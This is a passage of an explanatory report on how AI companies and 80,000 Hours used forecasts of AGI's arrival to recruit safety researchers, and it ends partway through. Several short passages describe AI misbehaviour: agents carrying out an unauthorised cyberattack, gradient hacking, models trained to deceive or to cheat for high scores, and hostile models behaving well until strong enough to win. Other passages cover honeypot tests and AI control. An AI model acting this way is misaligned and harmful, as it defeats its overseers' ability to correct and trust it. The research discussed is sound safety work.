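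The advertisements' omission of the years is weak evidence about what Anthropic's managers believed, because it has ordinary explanations. Anthropic uses the same passages on its mission and working style in all of these advertisements and keeps each one online for months, so a forecast would soon be out of date. It also had no need to argue for urgency with applicants who already had "some familiarity with technical AI safety research", because they would have met the argument elsewhere.

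Safety staff also wrote about urgency outside the hiring process. In *The Checklist*, an essay about what success at AI safety would involve, Anthropic safety researcher Sam Bowman wrote that most of the work has to happen before transformative AI, and that things were "likely more urgent than they appear". Bowman is another of the fellowship's possible mentors, and a keen applicant would probably read his work before an interview.

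### The 2026 essays, from "decent chance" to slowing down

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gave two reasons for thinking there was a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few. First, he argued that if the trend of the past decade continued, AI would surpass people at almost every task within a few years at most. Second, AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on its successors. He thought that within one to two years, a generation of AI might be able to build the next one by itself.

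Amodei also hedged heavily. Near the start of the essay, he wrote that nothing in it was meant to convey certainty "or even likelihood", and that AI might not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagined. This is hard to square with "a very strong chance", which is a statement of likelihood. He probably believed the odds but wanted his warnings to be worth reading even if they were wrong. A footnote adds that many of the effects on society could take a few years longer than the technology itself, which matters for career plans.

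The year 2027 appears in the essay mainly as part of a thought experiment. Amodei asked readers to suppose that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appeared somewhere in about 2027, and to think like the national security adviser who has to respond. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented this as his "strong belief that within a year or two" the world would face a country of geniuses. Amodei had used stronger wording for the next few years than for the next one or two, but Axios applied the stronger wording to the shorter period.

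In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* made a conditional forecast that pointed to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The early end of his range had slipped by a year, while his wording had strengthened from "could" to "decent chance" to a conditional "likely". This pattern fits both a forecaster who was a little too early but grew more confident as he watched the models improve, and one who always thinks powerful AI is about a year and a half away. Only the arrival of powerful AI, or a long delay, could show which explanation is right.

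Three months later, Amodei changed his advice. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can catch up. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, one reason he gave was that AI was getting better at developing more advanced AI, which could push progress beyond what people can understand and control. The other was that OpenAI's agents had carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* adds that in his view self-improvement was already "starting to happen", though not yet in fully autonomous form. Mint also reports that days before the essay was published, Anthropic researchers had warned that AI "could kill us all by the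 end of the decade".

This was a considerable change of position. In April 2025 Amodei had compared attempts to slow the industry down to stopping a freight train with one's toe. In January 2026 he still called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", although he saw room for a slight moderation if export controls held China back. But he had written in a footnote to the 2025 essay that a slowdown would be "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence of the dangers of autonomous AI emerged. The Hugging Face attack seems to have been at least part of that evidence for him.

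The change affects what he was implicitly telling recruits. His earlier essays took the speed of AI more or less as given, so the main way to finish safety work in time was to do it faster, with more people. In September he also wanted to slow AI down and spend the time gained on alignment, interpretability and testing, among other things. Safety researchers would be needed just as much, but a slowdown would make it less important to join this month rather than next year. Applicants can't count on a slowdown, though, because it depends on competitors and governments. Amodei asked for coordination among companies in democratic countries first and then for agreements with authoritarian states, which he admitted would be difficult to verify.

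### Why a company that fears AI builds it

Anthropic's reasons for building AI have changed less than its predicted dates for powerful AI. The simplest reason is that others would build it anyway. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that if one company holds back, "others will do so nearly as fast", and that if all companies in democratic countries held back, authoritarian governments would carry on. On this view, Anthropic's absence would hardly delay powerful AI and would leave it to developers who worry less about safety. Much depends on how long the delay would be, which he did not estimate. A few months might matter little in a decade-long effort, but would matter a lot if powerful AI were one to two years away.

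The second reason, which bears most directly on recruits, is that safety research needs the most capable models, as Anthropic argued in 2023. Some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods also need a capable model to work. In debate, for instance, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer, which helps only if they argue well. Researchers also have to see how methods change as models grow. And if future models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need convincing evidence of the danger, which Anthropic expected to be possible only with large models.

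In *The Checklist*, Bowman argues that the safety work depends in large part on access to frontier technology, so a shortage of compute or a failed training run would be a problem for the safety researchers too. This makes it hard for people who join to reduce the risk to be indifferent to the company's commercial and technical success, and gives them a reason to want it to stay ahead.

It is less clear how much of the work needs inside access. In 2023 Anthropic argued that it had to develop AI systems itself, because paying to use someone else's model was not enough for interpretability, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and reinforcement learning. Yet two years later Amodei was encouraging academics to take up interpretability, and the fellows Anthropic recruits for 2026 work mainly with open-source models and publicly available services, including on interpretability.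 This suggests that outsiders can do much useful safety research, at least to the standard of a published paper. The 2023 argument still looks sound for problems that show up first in the newest models.

Anthropic's third reason is influence over competitors. Amodei calls this a race to the top, in which a company shows that it can be careful and still succeed commercially, so that others have to compete on safety. His threat to sell interpretability as a product was meant to start such a race. The strategy requires Anthropic to be successful enough to worry its rivals, so staying near the frontier is again part of the safety plan.

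In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that research motivated by safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and said it had to avoid this. It generally did not publish its capabilities research. It had trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but held Claude back from public release until the gap to the best public models had narrowed. By January 2026 Amodei was describing how much Claude sped up Anthropic's work on the next generation of models, and the restraint of 2022 no longer described the company that recruits were joining.

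The 2023 post also describes what safety researchers would do in three scenarios, since nobody knows how hard the problem is. If safety turns out to be easy, their methods help people get the benefits of AI sooner. If it is hard but solvable, they find ways to train powerful systems safely, and Anthropic thought its work would matter most in this case. If it is close to impossible, their job is to prove it and raise the alarm, so that the world can stop the development of dangerous AI. That last task is unusual for a company to want from its staff, since success would mean arguing against its own main product, and it is also where researchers would most need managers who are prepared to listen.

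In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) recalled that he had once faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He answered that the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He mentioned the safeguards that developers put in place, how carefully they train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic hires safety researchers to work on the first three. Executives and, where the law requires it, governments decide whether to hold a model back.

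## Google DeepMind: near AGI as a belief sought in applicants

OpenAI and Anthropic published their predicted dates for AGI in announcements and essays. Google DeepMind's safety researchers have recruited largely through team hiring posts, and the main ones, from May 2022, February 2025 and July 2026, include no year for AGI. In 2022 the researchers did not mention AGI's arrival. In 2025 they argued that their company was one of the most likely to build AGI. In 2026 they listed the belief that AGI might come soon among the qualities they wanted in a colleague.

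### The posts of 2022, 2025 and 2026

In May 2022 DeepMind advertised jobs on two London teams that were trying to make AGI "go well". The Alignment team ran many small projects, and the Scalable Alignment team tried to make the most promising methods work on the strongest models. Most of the post explained the research, which was also the main attraction for applicants. Members of the Alignment team could start almost any project if they convinced a manager that it reduced existential risk about as well as the alternatives and found enough colleagues to help. Existential risk was therefore central to the job, but DeepMind wrote nothing about when it might materialise.

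DeepMind did not ask every applicant to share the concern either. Scalable Alignment welcomed people who cared more about other harms from language models, provided they wanted to remove even the subtle ones that humans struggle to notice. DeepMind looked for an understanding of the "basic motivation for AI alignment" and an ability to reason about systems nobody had built yet. An interviewer might ask whether an AI assistant that learned about its own training would "gradient hack", or manipulate that training to shape what it became. The question had no correct answer, candidates could ask what the term meant, and someone who thought AGI was fifty years away could have done well.

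By February 2025, Google DeepMind was making an explicit case for joining. It argued that safety measures mattered especially there because it was one of the most likely places to develop AGI and cared about AGI safety. It said that preparing those measures let Google describe them in its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, which could influence what other developers and governments expected. It also said that staff had frontier models and a great deal of compute. A footnote to the word AGI gave some other names for it but no date.

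The first of these reasons is about where AGI will appear, not when. A reader who expects AGI in 2045 could accept it, though they would have less reason to think today's leading companies will still be ahead. The only deadlines in the post were for the team's own work. Shah, who leads the team, listed six things he hoped it would accomplish by the end of 2025 and guessed it would manage four or five. He also encouraged people to apply even if they wanted to start much later.

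Shah's strongest argument for needing recruits was a shortage of people. Superalignment had struggled to get compute, but Shah wrote that compute held back none of his team's current projects. He estimated that adding up to 25% more people would have about ten times the impact of adding the same percentage of compute, and warned that if the team grew faster than that, the next hire could do more harm than good. This supports the last step of the urgency argument, that one more person makes a difference, better than the other laboratories' texts do. But it is a recruiter's own estimate, and it compares adding people with adding compute, not hiring one applicant with hiring the next best.

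In July 2026 Farquhar and Shah repeated much of the 2025 case. They brought up near AGI elsewhere in the post, when describing whom they were looking for. Under "mission alignment" they wrote that team members are "bought into the idea that AGI might come soon", that it creates potentially existential risks, and that they have a responsibility to do something about it. They added that members disagree significantly about the details and the best plan.

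A CV alone often doesn't show this, so they strongly encouraged applicants to include a note with one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and another on why they wanted to work with the team. For anyone whose previous jobs had no visible connection to extreme risks from AGI, they called it "really important" to explain the change of direction.

Other recruitment texts for the same team emphasized belief less. The minimum qualifications in Google's formal advertisement for a research engineer, posted that month, include a degree or equivalent experience, three years of software or machine-learning work, and experience with research teams, but nothing about AGI's arrival. In a separate post for applied interpretability researchers, Google DeepMind described its ideal candidate by experience, although it justified the work as helping to prevent existential risk. An applicant who came through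 a job board may never have learned that the explanatory paragraph mattered. With so few posts to compare, some of the change between 2025 and 2026 could also be a difference in wording.

### Persuading recruits and selecting them

Suppose an engineer who builds shopping recommendations thinks AGI is at least thirty years off. Amodei's essays give a date and some reasons for it, and if they convince her, she may apply to Anthropic because of them. Farquhar and Shah's post tells her that the people on the team think AGI might be near, but doesn't argue that it is, so she will probably conclude that the job is for somebody else and not apply.

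She should therefore ask different questions about the two texts. If a company offers near AGI as a reason to join, she needs to know how likely it is, because she would be giving something up for that reason. If a company uses belief in near AGI as a hiring criterion, she needs to know whether she shares the belief and what it would be like to work with people who do. If AGI then takes another forty years, that undermines the reason to join, but the criterion could still have been sensible.

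Farquhar and Shah justify the criterion by saying that the team gets a lot done because its members share the same outlook. The kind of work also matters, and they give the example of honeypot evaluations, which test whether a model misbehaves when it seems to have a chance to get away with it. They do not expect these tests to matter much for current systems or for superintelligence, but think they plausibly will for systems in between. Someone who expects those intermediate systems in 2060 would see little point in building the tests now.

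Selecting for a belief also has drawbacks. Applicants now know what to write, and it is hard to tell from a paragraph whether they believe it. Farquhar and Shah ask for blunt language and real reasons, which helps a little. The team may also lose useful sceptics. Farquhar and Shah admit that their focus on future systems has probably made them late to some opportunities with present ones, which colleagues less sure that AGI was close might have spotted sooner.

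The distinction is not perfectly clean, because a hiring criterion can also persuade. A reader who learns that researchers with access to unreleased models think AGI might come soon gets some evidence that it might, but that evidence is weaker than it looks if the team chose them partly for thinking so. The criterion is also loose, since someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years could meet it. It mostly excludes people who dismiss the possibility, and few of them would apply to an AGI safety team.

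Elsewhere in the company, one job was based on the premise that AGI would arrive. 404 Media reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was advertising for a "post-AGI" research scientist to study how AGI would affect economics, law, health and education, and how it might lead to superintelligence.

### "Plausible" by 2030

Two months after the 2025 hiring post, the team published the safety roadmap that Shah had told applicants to expect that year. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were "highly uncertain" when powerful AI would arrive but found it plausible that developers would build it by 2030.

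The 2025 hiring post was published too early to repeat the paper's date. The 2026 post could have repeated it but did not, though Farquhar and Shah linked to the paper and wrote that their approach had changed little in outline. In a companion post, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) called the paper the best place to read about the team's overall vision. The year appears in the paper's opening summary, so an applicant who followed the link would soon have found it. Google DeepMind's readers thus reach the date through the advertisement, whereas Anthropic's could read a dated essay before reaching an undated advertisement.

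The forecast is for what the researchers call Exceptional AGI, a system that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. This system is less capable than Amodei's powerful AI, yet the company's researchers named a later year for it than Amodei did for his.

Shah and colleagues support the date in two stages, first arguing that current methods will keep improving until at least 2030. The compute in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year, and they cite Sevilla and colleagues (2024), who found that a run in 2030 with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 was technically feasible. Better algorithms had also doubled the effect of a given amount of compute roughly every eight months. If both trends last five years, compute grows about 1,000-fold, the same increase Anthropic assumed in 2023, and better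 algorithms multiply its effect by about 180.

This makes continued progress likely, but it can't show that AI will reach the 99th percentile of skilled adults by 2030. For that, the researchers cite other people's forecasts. Those that state a median put advanced AI, variously defined, between 2040 and 2061. Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecast gives a 15% chance by 2030 of AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. The paper's most striking support for an early date is an 80% forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, but it concerns a test in which an AI must convince at least two of three judges, in two-hour interviews, that it is human. Passing that test would fall far short of matching the best professionals at most desk work. On this evidence, all from 2024 or earlier, "plausible" seems the right word.

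The possibility of AGI by 2030 still shaped the work. The researchers wanted an "anytime" approach, with protections that a developer could quickly add to the way it already trains models. They left out more foundational research that could take many years, while granting that it might bring greater safety benefits. The plan therefore has little to offer a mathematician who hopes to spend a decade on theoretical guarantees. The reasoning doesn't depend on 2030 being likely, since protections that are ready early are still useful if AGI comes late. But the team gives up slower research, and that loss is greater if AGI turns out to be far away.

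### Shah's case for joining

Farquhar and Shah also point applicants to a long interview that Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours recorded with Shah on 4 December 2025. Shah stressed that he was giving his own opinions and not Google's.

Shah told 80,000 Hours that it would take "quite a while, like a decade maybe" for AI to be barely on par with human AI researchers. He disagreed with the many people who expected AI to speed up its own development sooner, once it could write code far better than any person. He thought this confused a better tool with a larger workforce. Microscopes helped biologists work faster, but they did not make science accelerate without limit. He argued that such acceleration would require AI systems that could come up with ideas across the whole of AI research, so that running more copies was like hiring more researchers. He also expected the first systems capable of this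 to be expensive, possibly more so than the people they replaced.

Shah's estimate puts AGI at about 2035, though the team he leads seeks people who think it might come soon. He remarked that a decade would once have counted as "extremely short timelines" and now counts as medium to long. "Soon" in the hiring post may therefore cover ten years or more, but an applicant who had just read Amodei's January essay could easily take it to mean one or two.

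Shah also doubts that AI will turn against people by default. He has found arguments that make catastrophic misalignment (an AI with harmful goals of its own causing a disaster) plausible, but none that make it the expected outcome. He agreed that developers could easily train models to deceive them by accident, but he expected training tasks to last a week or a month at most. A model trained that way would most naturally learn to cheat for a high score by the end of the task, while taking over the world requires much longer-term goals. He thought that many recorded cases of models scheming looked like role-play, and that developers would see many of the underlying problems in advance.

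The good behavior of today's models did not reassure him, because the problems that first worried him, such as overseeing a system whose reasoning people cannot follow, have yet to arrive. He also accepted that a capable, hostile model might behave well until it was strong enough to win. He does the job because he thinks a plausible disaster is enough to justify a great deal of work. This makes his pitch easier to accept than one that requires believing catastrophe is likely, since a person who puts the risk at 5% can agree with it as readily as one who puts it at 60%.

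Shah's main reason for joining was that company safety teams are "probably the biggest force" in what is actually done, technically, to make AI systems safe, which has nothing to do with when AGI arrives. Google has to make a single Gemini model satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage something else. His team has plenty of ideas but finds it harder to implement them, which outsiders cannot do, so it increasingly wants software engineers who will get the obvious thing done. But Shah also credited Redwood Research with the most useful external work on AI control, which means limiting and monitoring a model so that it can't do serious harm even if its goals are bad. Google expects to rely on control in the medium term. His claim about company teams therefore seems stronger for implementing safety measures than for inventing them.

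Shah saw less need than Leike had to prepare for automated alignment research. He expected that once AI can speed up capabilities work, it will speed up alignment work in much the same way, so the team can do other things now and adapt later. If he is right, this part of the safety work doesn't have to be finished before powerful AI arrives, and the second step of the urgency argument is somewhat weaker. But he said the company must be willing to spend compute on it, and OpenAI had trouble keeping its promise to its own recruits on this point.

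He was more worried that governments would fail to keep up, because they might be unwilling to use AI in their own work. When asked what else he would do, he said his top two choices were helping governance move faster and producing independent scorecards of how well the companies handle safety. He did not name another laboratory.

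## 80,000 Hours and the advice to work at frontier companies

80,000 Hours, which interviewed Shah, is named after the number of working hours in an average career. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016. It does not build AI, so someone who doubts a company's claims about AGI might well turn to it for a second opinion. But it depends on laboratory staff to appear on its podcast, comment on drafts and provide forecasts.

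### Four routes to a laboratory job

80,000 Hours reaches possible recruits mainly through career reviews, free one-to-one advice, a job board and a podcast. The career reviews are articles on whether a kind of job does good and whom it suits, and the podcast interviews people working on pressing problems. According to a review of its own work (80,000 Hours, 2025), its advisers held 1,317 calls in 2024, about one for every seven applications. The job board carried about 5,500 vacancies, and the podcast's 45 interviews contributed to roughly 375,000 hours of listening. 80,000 Hours also sends hiring managers lists of promising candidates, a service it stopped in 2021 and restarted in 2023.

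Some interviews on the 80,000 Hours podcast come close to recruiting. Soon after OpenAI launched Superalignment in 2023, Jan Leike went on the podcast and described the jobs he wanted to fill. He said applicants needed neither a PhD nor previous work on alignment. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, advised people who wanted to work at an AI company. The podcast also interviews people outside the companies, such as Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research.

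It is hard to say how many people end up at a laboratory this way. By mid-2025, 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity through its job board in 2024, and thought its records might miss up to two-thirds of the true number. Its *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 reported about 181 new placements, found through a survey of 91 organisations. Among the 45 organisations with usable answers, applicants from the board made up about 21% of the top candidates, although the number of weaker applicants had also grown. These totals cover every kind of employer, so they do not show how many people went to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They also include any people who would have found their jobs without the board.

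### The review of laboratory jobs, 2023 and 2024

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours published a career review on working at a leading AI laboratory. The current version, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), is a substantial revision from August 2024. Both versions give the overall recommendation "it's complicated", because the organisation thinks that some of these jobs are among the best ways to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe and that others make one more likely. The revised advice is much more cautious.

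The biggest change was in how far 80,000 Hours trusted the companies. In 2023 it wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety". It thought any or all of them might be reducing overall risk while staying at the frontier, though it wasn't sure. In the revision, it set out its concerns about OpenAI, including the fight over Altman's dismissal and the collapse of Superalignment. It also warned that managers and staff would be excited to describe the good their company does. Most of them would be honest, it wrote, but the companies select people who believe in their decisions. It advised readers to look instead at a company's spending and deals.

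80,000 Hours also expanded its list of jobs to avoid. In 2023 it warned against work that makes the training of very large models more efficient, and against marketing, commercialisation and fundraising, unless the applicant felt "awesome" about the laboratory. It guessed that many other jobs advancing AI capabilities, especially junior ones, would be harmless or even useful. By 2024 it thought the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies probably bring powerful AI closer. It extended the warning to product, design, communications, human resources, sales and operations, with the same exception for people who really trust the company.

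It still recommended four groups of jobs:

- technical safety research and engineering
- some research and advocacy on how to govern AI
- writing and applying a company's own safety policies
- information security, such as stopping thieves from copying a model

80,000 Hours argued that people in these jobs can reduce risk even if their employer as a whole makes things more dangerous. How much the employer matters depends on the job. 80,000 Hours guessed that securing powerful systems does good at any company, while communications work might do harm at an irresponsible one. It had also heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety posts try out for other roles. An applicant who did so could end up in a job that 80,000 Hours advises against.

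80,000 Hours listed the chance to shape a laboratory's approach to safety among the main benefits of joining in 2023. Its revision treated this only as a possible bonus, perhaps because several people who had tried to change OpenAI from inside had just resigned. It still valued "career capital", meaning the skills, contacts and reputation that a job provides, but gave more space to drawbacks, such as agreements that stop former staff from criticising their employer and pay that makes it hard to leave. It also pointed to alternatives in government institutes, non-profits and universities.

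One argument in the revision concerns the last step of the urgency argument, whether an extra recruit makes a difference. In reply to the claim that a harmful job does no extra harm because somebody else would do it anyway, 80,000 Hours said that a job offer is a reason to think you would do the work better than the runner-up. It added that high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent. If that is right, it applies to useful work as much as to harmful work, so a good safety researcher makes a difference, as does a good researcher who makes models more powerful. The reply doesn't show how large the difference is, and 80,000 Hours conceded that replaceability is usually too hard to model.

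### The dispute over OpenAI's jobs

While 80,000 Hours was revising the review, a forum user called Raemon criticised its job board. Raemon's *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024) argued that OpenAI had been manipulative and reckless and had failed to prioritise serious safety work, so effective altruism organisations should stop giving it free help with recruitment. Raemon accepted that some people might do good there, but thought it took unusual skill and knowledge of the company, which a job board does not select for. Raemon objected less to the career review, because it at least laid out the considerations. Raemon would also have removed Anthropic's jobs from the board, though that case seemed less clear.

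Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied on 3 July in the thread under Raemon's post. He agreed that OpenAI had shown "a significant level of manipulativeness" and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise existential safety. But he did not regard a listing as an endorsement of the employer, and he had already limited OpenAI's listings to information security and direct safety work. He argued that security staff do good even at a reckless company, because it is better for the world if its models don't leak. He thought talented people should still take the safety jobs, even if they had little power and came second to the people making models more capable.

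Raemon then asked how Barnes would notice if OpenAI labeled work "alignment" when it mainly improved the company's products. Raemon gave a 60% chance that one job OpenAI had advertised as alignment was mostly capabilities work. Barnes answered that he relied largely on each team's description of its purpose. He would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI rewrote its goal to emphasize safety less.

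The Superalignment team would have passed both of Barnes's tests. It published research within six months and its stated goal stayed the same until OpenAI disbanded it, but managers refused its requests for compute. The tests could reveal that a safety team does no safety research, but not whether the company will support a team that does. A year is also a long time to wait for someone who joined because AGI might be a few years away.

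A commenter called Elizabeth thought that anyone who heard of OpenAI's vacancies only through the 80,000 Hours job board was unlikely to contribute much, since OpenAI was already the best-known AI company. She thought a listing was more likely to sway someone who already knew about the job and was hesitating, because that person would take it as approval. Another commenter argued that an interview with the leader of Superalignment on the 80,000 Hours podcast makes listeners want to work for OpenAI, however carefully 80,000 Hours tells them to think for themselves.

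Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, suggested dividing the board into employers that 80,000 Hours was willing to endorse and a longer list of jobs that might do good. This seems a better answer to Elizabeth's objection than a disclaimer, because readers would see the difference without reading the small print. However, 80,000 Hours would have had to say which list Anthropic and Google DeepMind belonged on, and in 2023 it had not felt confident enough to recommend one laboratory over another.

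Barnes kept the listings, changed the disclaimers on 5 July and revised them again about a month later. The critics had some effect, mainly on the wording around the jobs. One critic complained that the board still listed 33 vacancies at Anthropic.

### Ties to Anthropic

80,000 Hours is connected to Anthropic through its funding. In a footnote to the review, 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky cofounded Coefficient Giving, its largest funder. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The review includes the footnote because it links to an article by Karnofsky on what AI companies can do to reduce risks. Readers who don't open the notes would miss the disclosure.

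80,000 Hours has other links to the companies. Its review thanks Shah, whose employer it assesses, for feedback. Karnofsky has been a guest on its podcast, and the suggested reading includes an essay about leaving Coefficient Giving for Anthropic. These people know the subject well, and it makes sense to consult laboratory employees when writing about laboratory jobs.

The advice does not seem to favour the companies, since 80,000 Hours tells readers to avoid most jobs at all of them and to be financially and psychologically ready to quit. But its detailed criticism is of OpenAI, while Anthropic appears mostly as a good example, for instance as the company whose policy on dangerous models seems to have influenced the others. There was a fair case for treating them differently in August 2024, because OpenAI had just lost many of its safety staff. Still, an adviser biased towards Anthropic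 might have written much the same thing, so applicants have some reason to consult a harsher critic before accepting a job there. Daniela Amodei's equity in OpenAI would have been a reason for 80,000 Hours to criticise OpenAI less, which it did not do.

### AGI by 2030 and "the next few decades"

80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (March 2025) announced that the organisation would concentrate its new work on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. The organisation considered it "plausible that frontier AI companies will develop AGI by 2030", which was much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, but far from guaranteed. It based this view on the resources flowing into AI and the speed of recent progress. The following month, Shah and his colleagues at Google DeepMind also called 2030 "plausible", partly because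 of growing compute. Because the two views rest partly on the same evidence, their agreement supports the date less than it would if they had used different evidence.

The expected date also influenced the help 80,000 Hours offered. It had restarted its headhunting service partly because programmes with quick results became more attractive as transformative AI (AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution) seemed more likely to come soon. After the announcement, 80,000 Hours reported that its advisers had begun approaching talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon. Barnes was reworking the job board to highlight AGI-related jobs.

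Although 80,000 Hours thought AGI might arrive by 2030, it did not advise everyone to join an AI company. Its announcement gave AI companies as an example of workplaces where people can do a lot of accidental harm. It also said that not everyone who wants a high-impact career should work on AI, and suggested that readers check whether their plans fit their own best guess about when AGI will arrive.

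Some supporters disliked the change. On the Effective Altruism Forum version of 80,000 Hours (2025), a commenter wanted a separate brand for the work on AGI, so that people could still get advice on other causes. A member of staff replied that the website "doesn't really fully reflect the urgency we believe is warranted". In *80,000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a newcomer to the movement called the change potentially justified but was wary of how little transparency and consultation there had been.

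In September 2026, the 80,000 Hours review of laboratory jobs still said that the companies could succeed in building highly powerful, general AI "fairly soon (potentially in the next few decades)", almost the same wording as in 2023. The page mentions a legal struggle that continued into 2025, so someone had edited it after the 2024 revision without changing the timescale.

The two statements are compatible, because 2030 falls within the next few decades, but they could lead a reader to different decisions. In the review, 80,000 Hours argues that career capital can matter more than direct impact for people near the start of their careers, partly because they have more time to use it. Someone who took a job in late 2026 and spent three years mainly learning would have about one year left to use the skills if AGI came at the end of 2030, and about twenty if it came in 2050.

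Someone who read only the review would probably conclude that there was no great hurry. Someone who read both pages should treat the 2025 statement as closer to what 80,000 Hours now thinks, and give somewhat less weight to jobs whose main benefit comes years later. 80,000 Hours called 2030 a plausible date for AGI but gave no probability, so readers shouldn't assume it expects AGI that year.

Predictions of imminent AGI also reached people who had never looked for career advice. In July 2025 80,000 Hours launched a YouTube channel with a film about *AI 2027*, a report that Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote after he left OpenAI. The film had 5.1 million views when 80,000 Hours published its review of its work. A commenter under *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* followed the links from the video to the careers page and then to the job board, where three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic,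 OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The commenter eventually found the article on whether to work at such companies, but it was much less obvious. This is one person's experience on one day, but the route resembled the one from Amodei's interpretability essay to Anthropic's vacancies.

### Advice in 2026

Some of the forecasts that 80,000 Hours passes on now come from inside the laboratories. On 7 May 2026 it recorded an interview with its cofounder Benjamin Todd about his new careers book. Qureshi (2026), the interviewer, writes in the introduction that some leading AI researchers see a 10% chance that AI begins to automate AI research in 2026 and a 60% chance by the end of 2028. In the interview itself, the 10% comes from forecasters Todd met in the San Francisco Bay Area in February. He trusted their records and was shocked to hear the figure. The 60% comes from an article by Jack Clark, a cofounder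 of Anthropic.

Todd thought Clark's figure reflected the views of many people in the laboratories, and said he had heard similar things from staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Laboratory staff use the tools every day and see them doing more of the work unaided, which is good evidence about how research is changing. They also work for companies that benefit when people believe AI is about to become very powerful. Five months earlier, the same podcast had carried a very different estimate, about a decade, from Shah, who also works at a laboratory.

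Todd described three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau that lasts for decades, and argued that the scenario a person should plan for depends partly on their career stage. A senior government official could lose the chance to use their current influence, while a new graduate has little influence yet and loses less by spending time on training. He also stressed that people could help without being technical researchers. Organisations working on these problems had told 80,000 Hours that they were short of people who could manage, hire, do the accounts or write for the public, and Todd said it was possible to move into such work within a couple of months.

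80,000 Hours also treats the near date as a reason for people who already work at a laboratory to use their influence quickly, which may mean leaving. In *What should you do next?*, a 2026 page that accompanies a video about OpenAI, it tells them that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Todd's forecast suggests one reason. If AI systems do most of the research, a company needs its researchers less and can more easily ignore them. The page gives three examples. In one, OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. The other two are Kokotajlo and Jade Leung, who did the work that 80,000 Hours praises after leaving OpenAI. Leung once led OpenAI's governance work and is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute.

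### How a date changes the case for a doctorate

Suppose a student has to choose between taking a safety job now and doing a three-year doctorate first. A simple model shows how much the answer depends on the forecast. Assume that the median date for AGI is *m* years away and that, until it arrives, the chance of it arriving in the next year stays the same. The chance that it hasn't arrived then halves every *m* years, so the chance that it arrives during the doctorate is 1 − 2^(−3/*m*). This is about 65% with a median of two years, 29% with six years, and 10% with twenty years.

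The model can also be used to estimate how useful the doctorate would have to be. Suppose that only safety work done before AGI counts, and that the doctorate adds nothing until the student finishes. Because the yearly chance of AGI is constant, a student who graduates before AGI can expect to have as much time left as someone starting work today. With a median of two years, the student has only a 35% chance of graduating in time, so the doctorate would have to make each later year of work about 2.8 times (1 ÷ 0.35) as valuable.

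| Median wait for AGI | Chance in any one year | Chance during the doctorate | How useful each later year must be, compared with no doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29% | 65% | 2.8 times |
| 6 years | 11% | 29% | 1.4 times |
| 20 years | 3% | 10% | 1.1 times |

A doctorate that makes someone 50% more useful is therefore a mistake if the median forecast puts AGI two years away, slightly worthwhile at six years and clearly worthwhile at twenty. The model also fits Todd's point about careers. The official may gain nothing from three more years of study, but a graduate who could not get a research job today might be several times as useful after a doctorate, which could justify it even on the shortest forecast.

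Under the same model, someone who in March 2025 had a median of twenty years would have given AGI about an 18% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, while someone with a median of six years would have given it a nearly 50% chance. Either person could have called 2030 plausible, but only the first would also have talked naturally about "the next few decades". One forecast could account for both of 80,000 Hours' statements, but a student cannot tell from the word "plausible" which row of the table to use.

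The model's yearly chance of AGI is unlikely to stay constant. It would rise if AI began to speed up its own development, and fall if money or chips ran short. AGI probably won't arrive on a single day, and safety work might still matter afterwards, which would make waiting less harmful. A doctoral student can also do useful safety research before graduating, and can leave early if the evidence changes, whereas the model treats the three years as a fixed commitment with no output.

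A student who gives the three medians equal weight, instead of settling on one, would put the chance of AGI during the doctorate at about 35%. The student also has more options than the model includes, since Leike's team did not require a PhD and Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months. The model also rests on the assumption that the job does good, which 80,000 Hours itself says of only some jobs at these companies.

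## Are the claims commercial hype?

The AGI forecasts that a student might consider when deciding whether to do a doctorate come mostly from companies that earn more when people believe them. Critics suspect that these forecasts are marketing, and that researchers who change careers because of them have been persuaded by a sales pitch.

### The charge

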